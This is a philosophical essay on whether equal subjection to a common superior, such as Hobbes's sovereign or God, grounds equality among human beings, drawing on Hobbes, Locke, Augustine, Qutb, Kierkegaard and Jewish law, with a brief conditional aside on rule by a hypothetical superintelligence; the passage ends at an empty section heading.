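# Equal subjection to a common superior as a basis for equality among human beings

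## What does it mean to be equal under a common superior?

An old argument for human equality holds that people are equal because they are all equally subject to a common superior, such as a ruler or a god. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes applied it to subjects under a sovereign, and Jewish, Christian and Muslim writers applied it to human beings under God. Suppose the master of a household employs a cook, a gardener, a coachman and a maid. The master may give orders to all four, but they may not give orders to one another. If the coachman tells the gardener to clean his boots, the gardener can answer that he does not work for the coachman.

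The master is the common superior of the four servants. Horizontal equality is equality among those subject to a common superior, such as the cook and the gardener. Vertical hierarchy is the inequality between the common superior and those subject to it. Political philosophers already draw a similar distinction. *Vertical and Horizontal Egalitarianism* separates the relationship between state and citizen from the relationship among the people of a society, and Josse, in *Dworkin and Political Equality*, notes that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin found both dimensions within political power. *A brutal corrective to coerciveness*, a review of Dworkin in Times Higher Education, states bluntly that the citizens of a democracy may be equal as the source of its legitimacy, but the people who command are very different from the people who obey.

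Horizontal equality and vertical hierarchy can change independently. If the master puts the cook in charge of the other three servants, the four are no longer equals, but the vertical hierarchy is as steep as before, since the master can still dismiss the cook on a whim. If a new law requires the master to give notice and forbids him to strike his servants, the vertical hierarchy shrinks, but the servants' standing relative to one another stays the same. One kind of equality can also increase while the other decreases. If the master takes new powers over all his staff and also strips the cook of her command, the servants become more equal to one another but less equal to him. This case is the hard one to judge, because anyone who cares about equality has a reason to welcome one change and object to the other.

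Horizontal equality can also erode even if the superior appoints no one. If the maid carries in the master's breakfast and the others begin to pass their requests through her, she becomes an intermediary, someone who acts for the superior or controls access to it and so gains power over other subjects. In *Equality and Hierarchy*, Jonathan Wolff quotes the philosopher Marilyn Frye on the link between power and access. Frye observed that students fit their time to the professor's office hours, not the reverse. Wolff adds that a meeting with the head of a university nearly always takes place in the head's office, and that a proposal to meet in yours would feel like an inspection.

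### Relational egalitarianism

How much this matters depends on what one takes equality to be. Some egalitarians ask how a society should distribute goods such as income, opportunity or welfare, and argue chiefly about which good everyone should have in equal amounts. Relational egalitarians hold that equality is primarily about how people stand to one another, not how goods are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) dates the modern form of this view to a 1999 essay by Elizabeth Anderson, and reports the complaint that power is a relation that institutions create and maintain, rather than a thing people own. Four servants could have identical wages, rooms and holidays while one of them bullied the rest, and comparing what they have would not reveal the bullying. Relational egalitarians still care about goods, partly because great wealth can let its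 owners dominate or exploit others.

James Wilson (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Niko Kolodny's book of that name, describes a social hierarchy as made up of inequalities in power, authority and regard. Power is, roughly, the ability to decide what happens to someone else. Authority is the standing to give orders that other people take themselves to be bound to obey. Regard is the favourable treatment a person draws from others, such as respect, courtesy and a readiness to serve that person's interests. A robber with a knife has power over his victim but no authority, while a constitutional monarch gets a great deal of regard and has little power. The servants in the household might therefore be equal in authority, because none has the right to command another, but unequal in regard, if everyone stands up when the coachman comes in and nobody does for the maid.

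### The levelling claim and its gap

Set out in steps, the claim that a common superior levels those beneath it looks like this:

1. Every member of a group is subject to the same superior.
2. Every member is subject to it in the same way: none is exempt, and none has a share in the superior's own position.
3. People who are subject to the same superior in the same way are equal to one another.
4. Therefore the members of the group are equal to one another.

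Steps 1 and 2 describe a household or a kingdom, and they may be true of one and false of another. Step 3 is the doubtful one. Three and seven are both smaller than ten, but they are not equal. Similarly, people under the same superior are alike in that respect, but they can still differ in rank in any number of ways. A writer who wants to derive equality from common subjection has to explain what about the superior removes those differences or makes them irrelevant.

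Writers commonly explain equality under a common superior in four ways, often mixing them in the same passage, though they support different kinds of equality. Equality of rank means that no one has precedence over anyone else. Equality of worth means that each person's life and interests count as much as another's. Equality of authority means that no one has a right to command the others, and equality of treatment means that the same rules and penalties apply to everyone.

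According to the derived rank argument, none of the subjects' rank counts before the superior, because the superior granted all of it. For example, a teacher who has to leave the room might appoint one pupil as monitor. When the teacher returns, the post gives the monitor no claim against the teacher, who can end it at any time, and no extra mark in the spelling test. But the argument applies only to rank before the superior. While the teacher is away, the monitor's rank matters a good deal to the other pupils because the teacher backs it.

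Rank that comes from a superior can attract more deference than rank held in one's own right. The French philosopher Simone Weil, whom Wolff discusses, thought that people need to venerate their superiors as symbols of a realm high above all human beings, and that this realm gives the hierarchy its point. Much then depends on why the superior grants rank. In *Power and Equality*, Daniel Viehoff (2019) compares a doctor on duty, whose flashing light obliges other drivers to make way, with a lord whose crest obliges commoners to do the same. The privilege is identical, but people accept the doctor's because it serves everyone's interests equally, and the lord's because they think lords matter more. A common superior could grant rank for either reason.

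The comparison argument holds that the superior is so far above everyone else that the differences among those below are negligible. For example, a chess grandmaster might play all thirty members of a club at once and beat every one of them. The members may have argued for years about their places on the club's ladder, but those places make no difference to the result. The argument compares people by some excellence, which the writer then treats as a measure of worth.

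The comparison argument does not remove the differences between people. If one player's strength is 3 and another's is 7, the gap is 4 whether the strongest player scores 10 or 10 million. A higher top score shrinks the gap only as a fraction of the whole scale, and the stronger of the two will still beat the weaker. The step from excellence to worth is also open to doubt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, believing that human beings have equal moral worth is different from believing that they are equal in ability, talent or virtue. Philosophers who want a secular basis for equal worth usually look for a range property, one that all people have but may have in different degrees, such as the capacity to reason. The comparison argument needs no such property, only a longer scale. But if excellence does measure worth, the superior is worth more than everyone below it.

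A slave-owner could accept all of this, agree that he and his slaves are specks beside God, and still keep them. The sole master argument threatens him more directly because it concerns authority: all belong to one master, so none may be master of another. Similarly, a waiter cannot send another waiter to wash his car during a shift, because those hours belong to the restaurant. This is true even if one of them is better at the job or a better person. But the argument rules out only commands that the master has not authorized, and a restaurant owner is free to appoint a head waiter. It also assumes that somebody can own another's service or person. A reader who rejects that premise may still believe that no human being should be master of another, but will need a different reason.

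The impartial judge argument is about treatment. A superior above every faction can hold all subjects to the same rules. For example, two villages playing football might bring in a referee from a third, so that a foul by the landowner's son costs his side a free kick, as anyone else's would. The derived rank, comparison and sole master arguments all try to derive equality from the superior's position alone, but this one depends on the superior's conduct. The referee has to see the foul, know the rules and refuse the landowner's money. Coming from a third village removes one motive for bias, but the referee may still dislike a player. Whether a given superior treats its subjects alike therefore cannot be inferred from its position and has to be established by evidence.

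### Three conclusions

A writer who finds one of these arguments sound may draw any of three conclusions from it. The most modest is that the subjects are equal in the superior's eyes. A stronger one is that they ought to treat one another as equals. The third is the factual claim that they do treat one another this way. One of these can easily be true without the others. For example, a master may see no difference between his servants while the cook torments the maid. Servants may also treat one another as equals even though their master has an obvious favourite.

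To derive the subjects' duties towards one another from the superior's view of them, a writer must also assume that the superior sees them correctly or has the right to tell them how to behave. Believers readily grant both premises about God, but few people would grant either about an employer outside working hours. Even among believers, the resulting duties have often been limited. *Responding to Bejan and Hancock* (Liberty Matters, 2020), part of an exchange about the early Anglo-American world, points out that Reformed Protestants could believe in the moral equality of persons created in God's image without believing in equality in practice. The same exchange discusses the exclusion of women, children and servants from the polity. Secular thought has a similar gap between moral equality and equality in practice. Wolff remarks that people can treat one another with courtesy and respect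 in a deeply unequal society. He also doubts that the idea of equal moral worth, which every liberal theory presupposes, is enough to work out what equal social relations look like.

Philosophers also disagree about what subjects would have to do or think to relate to one another as equals. *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe* reports that some relational egalitarians require people both to regard and to treat one another as equals, and it argues for dropping the first requirement. The dispute affects how much a common superior could achieve. If treatment is enough, a master might secure equality in his kitchen by enforcing good conduct, whatever the cook privately thinks of the maid. If regard is necessary too, he would also have to change the cook's mind, which is harder to do by command. Treating someone as an equal also requires more than returning whatever treatment one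 gets, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that two people who dehumanise each other have an egalitarian relation.

### Rule by a superintelligence

Kings, gods and employers are the familiar common superiors. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human being in nearly every intellectual task, would be a new one. No such system exists as of October 2026, so any claim about people's relative standing under its rule is conditional.

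A superintelligence could also be more capable than everyone without ruling anyone, for example if it did nothing except answer questions. Rule by a superintelligence means that it makes the final decisions on matters that governments now settle, including what the law is and how to enforce it, and that no person or group can overrule it or switch it off. If a company's directors could still overrule it, they would be the real superiors, using the system to rule other people. If nobody can overrule it, presidents and company directors are subjects along with everyone else.

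## How does Hobbes get equality among subjects from an absolute sovereign?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people can live in peace only under a sovereign, a man or an assembly with supreme power whom no subject may justly punish or depose. Such a sovereign ranks about as far above the subjects as possible, but Hobbes held that in the sovereign's presence the subjects, dukes and ploughmen alike, are equal to one another. His argument is spread over six chapters and begins with an equality that exists even without a sovereign.

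### Equality without a ruler

In chapter 13, Hobbes describes people living without a government. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but nobody is safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. A champion wrestler might beat any of his neighbours in a fair fight, but two of them could kill him in his sleep. People are equal here in being vulnerable to one another. This equality requires only that everybody have the fairly small amount of power it takes to kill a human being, so it is compatible with large differences in strength.

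Hobbes is less convincing about equality of mind. He says that prudence is only experience, and that people gain it at the same rate in whatever they apply themselves to equally. He then remarks that almost everyone thinks himself wiser than most people, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than that every man "is contented with his share". Bejan (2023) observes in *Hobbes and Hats* that this is a joke rather than an argument.

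Natural equality leads to conflict. Two men who want the same field can each hope to win it, so each has a reason to attack first. Men also fight over insults, because each expects others to value him as highly as he values himself. Izukura points out in *Hobbes on Human Equality* that natural equality is therefore an essential cause of war, while peace requires equality in rights.

The link between them is in chapter 15, which sets out what Hobbes calls laws of nature, rules that reason discovers for staying alive. The ninth of these laws requires everyone to acknowledge other people as equals by nature. He argues for it by cases:

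1. If nature has made people equal, they should acknowledge that equality.
2. If nature has made them unequal, they still think themselves equal, and they will not make peace except on equal terms.
3. In either case, anyone who wants peace must admit the equality.

Hobbes is arguing against Aristotle, who held that wiser people are by nature fit to command and physically strong people fit to serve. Hobbes answers that very few people are so foolish that they would rather be governed by others than govern themselves, and that those who consider themselves wise rarely win when they fight everyone else. His tenth law applies the same principle to the terms of a peace. Nobody may keep a right that he would refuse to others, so a man who insists on carrying weapons must let his neighbours carry them too.

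### The covenant

People leave this condition by a covenant, a binding agreement that each person makes with every other. In chapter 17 of Hobbes's account, each gives up the right of governing himself to the same man or assembly, on condition that the rest do likewise. This satisfies the first two steps of the levelling claim, since everyone is subject to one superior and in the same way. Nobody brings an authority of his own into the commonwealth. Even fathers, who in Hobbes's account once had the power of life and death over their children, surrender that power when they found a state and keep only a claim to be honoured.

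Bejan (2022), in *Hobbes against hate speech*, finds the same idea in Hobbes's earlier book *The Elements of Law*. Hobbes wrote that people who set up a commonwealth are subjected as absolutely as servants are, and that this puts them "in equal estate". He added that freedom in a commonwealth is only "the honour of equality of favour with other subjects".

The covenant also places the sovereign above his subjects. He is not a party to it, so he has made them no promise that he could break. Each subject also counts as the author of everything the sovereign does, and Hobbes infers that a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice accuses himself. Hobbes allows that a sovereign can act wickedly but denies that he can, strictly speaking, wrong his subjects.

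### The source of honour

The sovereign creates rank after the covenant. In chapter 10, Hobbes treats a man's worth as his price, which is what others would give for the use of his power. A good general has a higher price in war than in peace. Dignity is the price the commonwealth sets on a man, which it shows by giving him offices and titles.

The sovereign's will alone determines what counts as this kind of honour. Hobbes gives the example of a king of Persia who honoured Mordecai by sending him through the streets in the king's own garment, on the king's horse. When another man asked to wear a royal robe as a reward for great service, the king agreed, provided that he wore it as the king's fool. Wearing the robe was an honour for Mordecai and a humiliation for the other man only because the king willed it so.

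In chapter 18 Hobbes explains why the sovereign needs this monopoly. People overrate themselves and underrate one another, and their quarrels about it lead to factions and war. The sovereign must therefore set a public rate of worth, and decide who takes precedence and what signs of respect people exchange. Hobbes aimed this derived rank argument at the aristocracy. Some lords of his day had inherited seats in the highest council of state and regarded them as theirs by right. Hobbes replied in chapter 30 that they might seem to keep such privileges by the sovereign's favour, but would gradually lose them if they contended for them as a right.

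### Servants and stars

Chapter 18 also contains Hobbes's best-known statement about equality among subjects. He writes that "in the presence of the master, the servants are equal" and have no honour at all, and that subjects are in the same position before the sovereign. Some subjects shine more than others when out of his sight, but in his presence "they shine no more than the stars in presence of the sun".

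He runs the two comparisons together, although they support different arguments. The servants illustrate the derived rank argument: a butler outranks a footman only because the master says so. The stars illustrate the comparison argument, since the sun does not give the stars their light. It merely outshines them. (The moon, which shines by reflecting the sun, would have been a better image for a duke.)

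The image of the stars also supports equality less than it seems to. In chapter 2, Hobbes explains why strong sensations drown out faint ones, and notes that the stars are as active by day as by night, though we cannot see them. A bright star is still brighter than a dim one at noon, and they reappear in the same order at dusk, so the differences remain, as they did in the chess club. Hobbes is unlikely to have meant the image to prove that subjects are equal in worth, since he defines worth as a price, and prices vary.

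Hobbes wrote the passage to answer writers who said that a king is greater than each of his subjects but less than all of them together. Bejan identifies one of these writers as Henry Parker, a Parliamentarian pamphleteer in the civil war, who concluded that the king was inferior to Parliament. Hobbes wanted to set the sovereign above lords and commoners combined, and the equality of subjects was a by-product of that aim.

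### The court of justice

In chapter 30 Hobbes turns the image into a rule for judges. He writes that the inequality of subjects "proceedeth from the acts of sovereign power", and so has no more place in the sovereign's presence than the inequality between kings and their subjects has before God. By the sovereign's presence he means a court of justice, where the judge acts for the sovereign. The comparison with God has a long religious history.

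The "therefore" in this passage is unjustified, because a king who has granted a rank can ignore it but need not. He might decree that no commoner may testify against a lord, and that privilege would be as much his creation as the lord's title. The derived rank argument shows only that lords have no privileges of their own to plead in court. Hobbes needs the impartial judge argument to show that the sovereign should refuse to grant them any.

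Hobbes had prepared for this argument in chapter 15, where he says that anyone who judges between two people must "deal equally between them", because otherwise they will settle the matter by fighting. He adds that nobody is fit to judge his own case, and that nobody should judge a case if he stands to gain profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory, because that expected gain is "an unavoidable bribe".

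A king may have a stake in his subjects' quarrels, but Hobbes gives two reasons for thinking that fairness is in his interest. One is that a monarch's wealth, power and reputation come from the strength of his subjects, so he gains little by letting some of them ruin the rest. The other is that he should fear what happens when great men can injure humble ones and go unpunished. The great men become insolent, and people come to hate them and try to pull down all greatness, even if the commonwealth falls with it. These are claims about what a prudent sovereign would do. They give no assurance about an imprudent one, or about one who favours his relatives despite the danger from his people.

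### A lord and a farmer

Suppose a farmer is slow to move his cart off the road, and a passing lord breaks the farmer's arm with a cudgel. The farmer owes the lord whatever signs of respect the sovereign has prescribed. If the sovereign has ruled that carts give way to lords, the farmer was wrong to dawdle. But the lord's title does not give him the right to hit anyone, and the eighth law of nature forbids him even to show contempt for the farmer by a look or a gesture. Nobody on the road can make him obey this law, because he has a horse, a cudgel and two grooms, and he may also own the farmer's land.

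In court, the judge has to decide whether the lord struck the blow and whether the blow broke the law. The two men contradict each other, and Hobbes requires the judge to give them equal credit. Without other evidence, the judge must look for a third witness. The lord's title is no defence. If the judge finds him guilty, his rank counts against him, because great persons "have least need to commit" violence. In equity, the sovereign may not pardon him for injuring a private man unless that man consents or receives reasonable compensation.

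The lord and the farmer are equal before the judge, but not once they leave the courtroom. The farmer still stands aside at the door to let the lord go first, and the lord may refuse to renew the farmer's lease. A farmer who expects this may hide the beating and say that he fell off the cart. Hobbes's equality before the judge therefore helps only subjects who reach the judge, and it doesn't help a subject whom the sovereign has beaten.

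### What the argument leaves in place

Hobbes grants that some subjects shine more than others when they are out of the sovereign's sight, which is where people spend most of their lives. The sovereign may also create new ranks whenever he likes. He appoints the ministers, magistrates and officers through whom he governs, and each of them has power over other subjects. Hobbes admits that under a monarchy a subject may lose everything he owns so that the king can enrich a favourite. He calls this a great and inevitable drawback, but answers that assemblies have even more favourites.

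Differences in wealth also remain, since the equal taxes Hobbes demands are not meant to narrow them. He reasons that life is equally dear to rich and poor, so both owe the state the same for defending it, except that the rich may owe more on behalf of the people who serve them. He would tax people on what they consume, so that a man who works hard and saves pays less than an idler who spends all he gets. But he wants the state to provide for people who cannot work.

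Under Hobbes's sovereign, then, subjects are equal in authority in one respect, since nobody may command others in his own right, and they are treated equally in court. They have little equality of rank in daily life. *A "Levelling fancy"*, a thesis on equality among Hobbes's subjects, notes that scholars discuss this equality much less than the natural kind. Hobbes asserts it often and forcefully, but according to the thesis, it is hard to say why, or what effect his claims have on the commonwealth he proposes.

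### The hats on the title page

The engraving at the front of *Leviathan* offers a clue to how subjects were supposed to behave towards one another. It shows a crowned giant whose body is made up of tiny people, all looking up at his face. Most of the men are wearing hats. In seventeenth-century England a man took off his hat to his superiors, and radicals such as the Levellers and early Quakers made a point of refusing. The hats in the engraving are odd because Hobbes tells subjects to honour their sovereign.

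Bejan gives two reasons why the men keep their hats on. The giant is the whole commonwealth, which the sovereign represents, so the men would be baring their heads to themselves. They are also equals, who do not owe each other this courtesy. She calls the result equality as indifference: the differences among the subjects are too small to matter from where the sovereign stands. But up close, a viewer can make out a soldier in a helmet, some bareheaded men on their knees, including a priest, and a few women in bonnets. Women showed respect by covering their heads, whereas a man who kept his hat on before a superior showed a lack of it. Bejan suggests that the women's lower place allowed the men to feel superior, even though the sovereign was indifferent to all of them.

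The engraving is uncertain evidence of Hobbes's views. Bejan concedes that nobody can know how far he directed the French artist, Abraham Bosse. Her best evidence is a second version of the picture, which Bosse drew for the copy that Hobbes gave to the future Charles II. In that version the people face outwards and their heads are bare. The contrast makes it likely that somebody chose the hats deliberately for the printed edition, but it does not establish what they were meant to convey.

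The Earl of Clarendon, a royalist and former friend of Hobbes, thought little of this equality. He wrote that the people delight in the word, but that it "signifies nothing more than keeping on their hats". Later critics of equality under a master pressed a similar charge much harder. Clarendon also called Hobbes a faithful Leveller. Bejan thinks this goes too far, because Hobbes expected subjects to respect whatever ranks the sovereign imposed, and thought that subjects who honoured a duke were really honouring the sovereign who made him one.

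### Were people equal in fact?

Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes believed in natural equality or only thought that peace required people to profess it. *Equality and Unsociability* (2023) reads chapter 13 literally, as claiming that adult men and women in the natural condition had roughly equal powers. Kinch Hoekstra disagrees in "Hobbesian Equality", a chapter of *Hobbes Today*. According to Bejan, Hoekstra argues that natural equality was already a commonplace of Christian and legal thought, and that Hobbes thought people must acknowledge it if they want peace, even though he did not regard it as strictly true.

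The ninth law of nature supports Hoekstra's reading. In it Hobbes says what follows if people are unequal, which he would not have needed to do if he had been content to rest the law on their being equal. But his answer for that case also depends on a fact, because people who think themselves equal can insist on equal terms only if they are dangerous enough for their refusal to matter. A toddler may be sure that he is his father's equal, but his father does not have to bargain with him. Hobbes therefore needs each person to be able to do serious harm to the others, even if their abilities are unequal.

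The dispute matters little in practice for relations among subjects, because the ninth law does not require sincerity. The lord need not believe that the farmer is his equal as long as he says so and behaves accordingly. Bejan argues that saying so was not enough for Hobbes, who also wanted people to show one another respect in everyday conversation and manners. She quotes the later Latin edition of *Leviathan*, where he says that reviling a man for his low status is iniquitous and dangerous to the commonwealth. This puts him on the side of treatment in the modern dispute over regard and treatment.

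### A sovereign whom his subjects can kill

The question of fact matters much more for the relation between subjects and sovereign. Hobbes's sovereign is a man or an assembly of men, who were everyone else's equals before the covenant and are still as easy to kill. Hobbes calls the commonwealth a mortal god, but its strength comes from its subjects. When his guards are bribed or asleep, a king in bed is no safer than anyone else.

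Hobbes denies that subjects may justly kill their sovereign, but he had seen his countrymen do it. He also mentions Tarquin, the king of Rome, who lost his throne because of an outrage one of his sons committed. Hobbes's warning about letting great men go unpunished has force because a sovereign who allows lords to maim farmers risks losing his throne or his life.

In chapter 31 Hobbes considers a ruler who runs no such risk. People set up sovereigns by consent, he says, because none of them was strong enough to rule the rest by force. If there had been a man of "power irresistible", he would have had no reason not to rule everyone by that power, as he saw fit. Hobbes thinks God reigns this way, and that God's right to rule comes from his power rather than from having created us.

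A human being with irresistible power is only a thought experiment, but the passage shows how much of the earlier argument depends on the ruler's weakness. A ruler whom nobody could harm would need no covenant and no strength from others. He would also lack the ordinary motive for obeying the laws of nature, including the law that judges must be fair, since those laws are rules for how vulnerable creatures can stay alive. His subjects could still kill one another, so they would still have reason to treat one another as equals, but they could no longer make him regret treating them unequally. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule or switch off would be a ruler of this kind.

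## How does subjection to God support equality among human beings?

Hobbes thought God's right to rule comes from irresistible power. Jewish, Christian and Muslim writers have more often held that human beings belong to God because he made or rescued them. Many inferred that no human being may be master of another (the sole master argument). Others pointed to how far God stands above everyone (the comparison argument). Believers have used both arguments to attack slavery, serfdom and the customs of deference, while other believers who read the same scriptures have defended all three.

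### A prior claim of ownership

The sole master argument appears in the Hebrew Bible in a law about debt. In Biblia's *Leviticus 25:38–55*, an Israelite who has become poor sells himself to a neighbour. The buyer must treat him as a hired worker and let him and his children go in the year of jubilee, every fifty years. God's reason is that he brought the Israelites out of Egypt, so they are his servants and nobody may sell them as slaves. If the buyer is a resident foreigner, the man's relatives may buy him back. The price depends on the number of years left until the jubilee, because the foreigner has bought the man's work for those years and not the man himself. For example, if the foreigner pays 40 shekels with twenty years to go, the family can free the man after fifteen years for 10 shekels.

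Rashi, an eleventh-century French rabbi whose commentary appears in WideTorah's *Leviticus 25:42*, explains the law by saying that God's deed of purchase has the earlier date. Someone who buys a stolen horse does not own it, even if he pays the full price in good faith. Similarly, no human being can own an Israelite, because God already owns him. It makes no difference how rich or virtuous the buyer is, or whether the Israelite agreed to the sale.

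The rabbis of the Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and debate, took the argument further. In the Bible, a slave who could go free but prefers to stay has his ear pierced at his master's door. In the Steinsaltz Center's *Kiddushin Daf 22b*, the first-century rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai explains that the ear is pierced because it heard God say at Mount Sinai that the Israelites were his slaves, and therefore not "slaves to slaves", yet the man went and got himself another master. Rashi's point about the deed concerns the person for sale, but this one also concerns the buyer, who is a slave himself and so is in no position to have slaves. Ben Zakkai condemns the man's choice to stay, but the law still allows it.

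The same idea also gave hired workers the right to quit. In Sefaria's *Babylonian Talmud, Baba Metzia, 10a*, the third-century rabbi Rav rules that a worker may leave even in the middle of the day, because the Israelites are God's servants and not the servants of other servants. Newman (2024), in *Bava Metzia 9-15*, explains that a day labourer who leaves keeps his wages for the hours he has worked. He may not leave if the employer cannot do without him and would suffer damage, as when flax will rot unless somebody lifts it out of the soaking pool. The employer may still be richer and give the labourer orders, but knowing that his workers can leave during the day gives him a reason to be civil to them.

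An argument from ownership applies only to the people the owner claims. In Leviticus, God's claim rests on the rescue from Egypt, which foreigners did not share, so it protects Israelites from one another but does not protect their foreign slaves. The same chapter of Biblia lets Israelites buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their sons for ever. The rabbis in the Steinsaltz Center text compare buying such a slave to buying a field, except that a field returns to its former owner at the jubilee and the slave does not.

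If God owns people because he made them, he owns everyone. In the Book of Job, Job listens to his slaves' complaints because the God who made him in the womb made them too, though he does not say that he freed them. The English philosopher John Locke built a general argument on this idea in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He calls human beings "the servants of one sovereign master", who sent them into the world on his own business. He argues that because they are God's property, only God may decide how long they live. He concludes that people may not kill one another or treat others as if they existed for their own use.

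Locke also concludes that nobody can sell himself into slavery. A slave-owner has the power to kill his slave, and a man cannot sell that power over himself because he does not have it. This is Rashi's argument about the deed, applied to all mankind. The argument excludes only some kinds of subordination. Locke denies that people are subordinate in a way that "may authorize us to destroy one another", but a servant is not subordinate in that way, and Locke accepts that people may hire servants. He even allows the victor in a just war to enslave captives, because he thinks they forfeited their lives by attacking.

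The argument assumes that whoever makes a person owns that person. Few people accept this about human makers, since it would mean that parents own their children, whom they in some sense make. Locke replies that parents don't know how to construct a child, and that God is the real maker. But a reader can agree that God made everyone and still doubt that a being able to think and choose is its maker's property.

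### Taking God's place

In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, the North African bishop Augustine says that a person who sets himself up as master of others also wrongs God. He describes a robber who demands prompt obedience at home and flies into a rage if he does not get it. If a whole city offered to serve this man as his household does, he would come out of hiding and call himself a king, but he would be no less greedy than before. Augustine says this kind of pride imitates God. It "abhors equality with other men under Him" and tries to impose its own rule on its equals.

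To show that people are equals in this respect, Augustine cites Genesis, where God gives human beings dominion over fish, birds and other animals. He notes that God did not give them dominion over one another, and that the righteous men of early times were shepherds, not kings. He nevertheless calls slavery God's just punishment for sin, and repeats St Paul's advice that slaves should serve their masters with good will until God brings all human power to an end.

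Sin might explain why slavery exists as a punishment, but it cannot explain why one sinner is a master and another a slave. Augustine believes that all human beings are sinners, and he himself says that many wicked masters have religious slaves. While slavery lasts, he offers masters and slaves only a partial equality. A good head of a household, he writes, distinguishes between his sons and his slaves in worldly goods but cares equally about their worship. He may correct disobedience with a blow, and he should find giving orders a greater burden than his slaves find taking them.

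Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian Islamist, thought that people should not wait for the next world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sayyid Qutb*, he in effect called for an Islamic revolution in his best-known book, *Milestones*, which he published in 1964 after his release from prison. The Egyptian government executed him two years later. Brookings' *Syed Qutb John Locke of the Islamic World* quotes his description of Islam as a declaration of "the freedom of man from slavery to other men".

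Qutb means more by slavery than Augustine does. He holds that only God may make law, so a person who makes laws on his own authority is claiming to be a god, and people who accept those laws are worshipping him. He cites a story in which Adi ibn Hatim, a Christian, objected to Muhammad that Christians do not worship their priests. Muhammad answered that they accept whatever their priests permit or forbid, and that this is worship. By this standard, an elected parliament enslaves people just as a king does.

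Brookings compares Qutb with Locke because both believed God gives people a freedom that comes before any government. Locke thought free and equal people could agree to set up a legislature and be bound by its laws, but Qutb thought this would only give them new masters.

### Orders in the master's name

The sole master argument allows for commands that the master has authorized, and Sir Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century defender of absolute monarchy, claimed that God had authorized kings. *How could humanity be fruitful and multiply if they are all slaves* explains that Filmer held that God appointed Adam sovereign over the whole earth, including Eve and all their descendants. On his view, kings ruled by the same fatherly authority. Filmer agreed with Locke that everyone is subject to God, but he concluded that people are not one another's equals.

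Locke accepted that God might set one person above another. He writes in the *Second Treatise* that people are equal unless the lord and master of them all has done this by a clear declaration. He therefore had to show that God had made no such declaration, and he spent much of the *First Treatise* doing so. He points out that in Genesis God grants dominion to "them", not to Adam alone, and that the grant covers animals and not people, as Augustine had also observed. He adds that even if Adam had been a king, nobody could now tell which of his descendants was the heir.

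These arguments are about what a text means, and human equality depends on the answer. If God has appointed nobody to rule, nobody may claim to rule by divine right. But if he has appointed a king, then people's subjection to God, which was supposed to make them the king's equals, obliges them to obey the king.

Qutb faces the same difficulty, although he says that God's rule consists in enforcing God's laws and is not rule by priests. Somebody still has to decide whether a given contract or punishment is lawful, and send men to carry out the decision. Qutb also tells believers to give their complete loyalty to the leaders of the Islamic movement. Those leaders would be intermediaries with power over everyone else, and a believer who disagreed with them would have trouble showing that he was disobeying them and not God. Non-Muslims would be even worse off. They could keep their beliefs, but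 they would live under religious laws they do not accept, and Qutb endorses a special tax on them. They would not be subject to the common superior in the same way as Muslims, so the levelling claim would fail for them at its second step.

### An infinite distance

The comparison argument does not rely on ownership or permission. It is weak in its ordinary form, because comparing two chess players with a grandmaster does not narrow the gap between them, however good the grandmaster is. But writers on religion usually say that God is infinitely greater than human beings, which makes the argument stronger.

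If the superior's excellence is infinite, any two people fall short of it by an infinite amount, just as two walkers on an endless road have equally far to go even if one has walked three miles and the other seven. In this respect the two people are exactly equal, whereas the chess players were only roughly equal.

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, in *Works of Love* (1847), gives the idea its strongest form by combining the infinite distance between God and human beings with God's command to love our neighbour, who can be anyone. Kierkegaard contrasts this with romance and friendship, in which we pick out people who suit us. He thinks a friend is a second self, so loving a friend is a kind of self-love. A neighbour need not resemble or please us. Kierkegaard writes that "this equality absolutely every man has, and he has it absolutely" (quoted in *Works of Love IV Love Without Preference*,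 2015). Karlsen (2019), in *Towards a Kierkegaardian Retreating of the Political*, treats the neighbour as the centre of Kierkegaard's idea of human equality.

Kierkegaard asks the reader to imagine sheets of paper that each have something different written on them but show the same watermark when held up to the light. *Kierkegaard and the problem of special relationships* discusses this image, in which the neighbour is the common watermark that we see only when the light of eternity shines through the differences between people. An essay from PEN America stresses how much this equality depends on the inequality between humans and God. For Kierkegaard, love between two people always has God as its middle term and rests on the absolute difference between the human and the divine.

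Being infinitely far below God cannot by itself explain why human beings are equal to one another but not to other animals, because a beetle is also infinitely far below God. Anyone who says that bishops and ploughmen are equals but that beetles are not must identify something that people share and beetles lack. Kierkegaard can say that God speaks to human beings and holds each of them responsible. Locke says that people have "like faculties", and he contrasts them with the lower creatures, which he thinks exist for our use. In both cases the equality depends partly on what human beings are like, and not only on how far they are below God.

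A difference between people that is trivial compared with God can still decide who commands whom. A landlord may own only a few hundred acres, but if they are the only land in the valley, the people who live there depend on that land for food and will have to do more or less as he tells them.

The argument doesn't help the tenants even as a complaint. If the landlord's advantages are nothing before God, so are the tenants' hardships, and the landlord can use the same comparison to dismiss them as trivial. To answer him, the tenants would have to show that their hardships matter to God although the landlord's rank does not. That may well be true, but it would follow from God's concern for them, not from God's greatness.

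Kierkegaard accepted that the equality he described left earthly ranks in place. In *Works of Love* he tells a poor charwoman not to busy herself with changing her position in the world so that people will call her "Madam", since her relation to God is already as good as a queen's. *Kierkegaard on indiscriminate love* defends a similar position, arguing that people can never achieve absolute equality in politics but should use it as a standard for judging political values. It warns that politics turns into a secular version of theocracy if people think they can achieve it. The warning is reasonable, but when no arrangement can meet a standard, people can easily accept it and change nothing. The charwoman's employer, for example, could agree with the whole argument without raising her wages.

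The comparison argument works well against one kind of vanity. An aristocrat who thinks his birth makes him a superior sort of being will find it hard to go on believing this while he is thinking about God. He loses one reason for ruling, though he may have others, for example that somebody has to keep order or that he commands the soldiers.

### Hats and serfs

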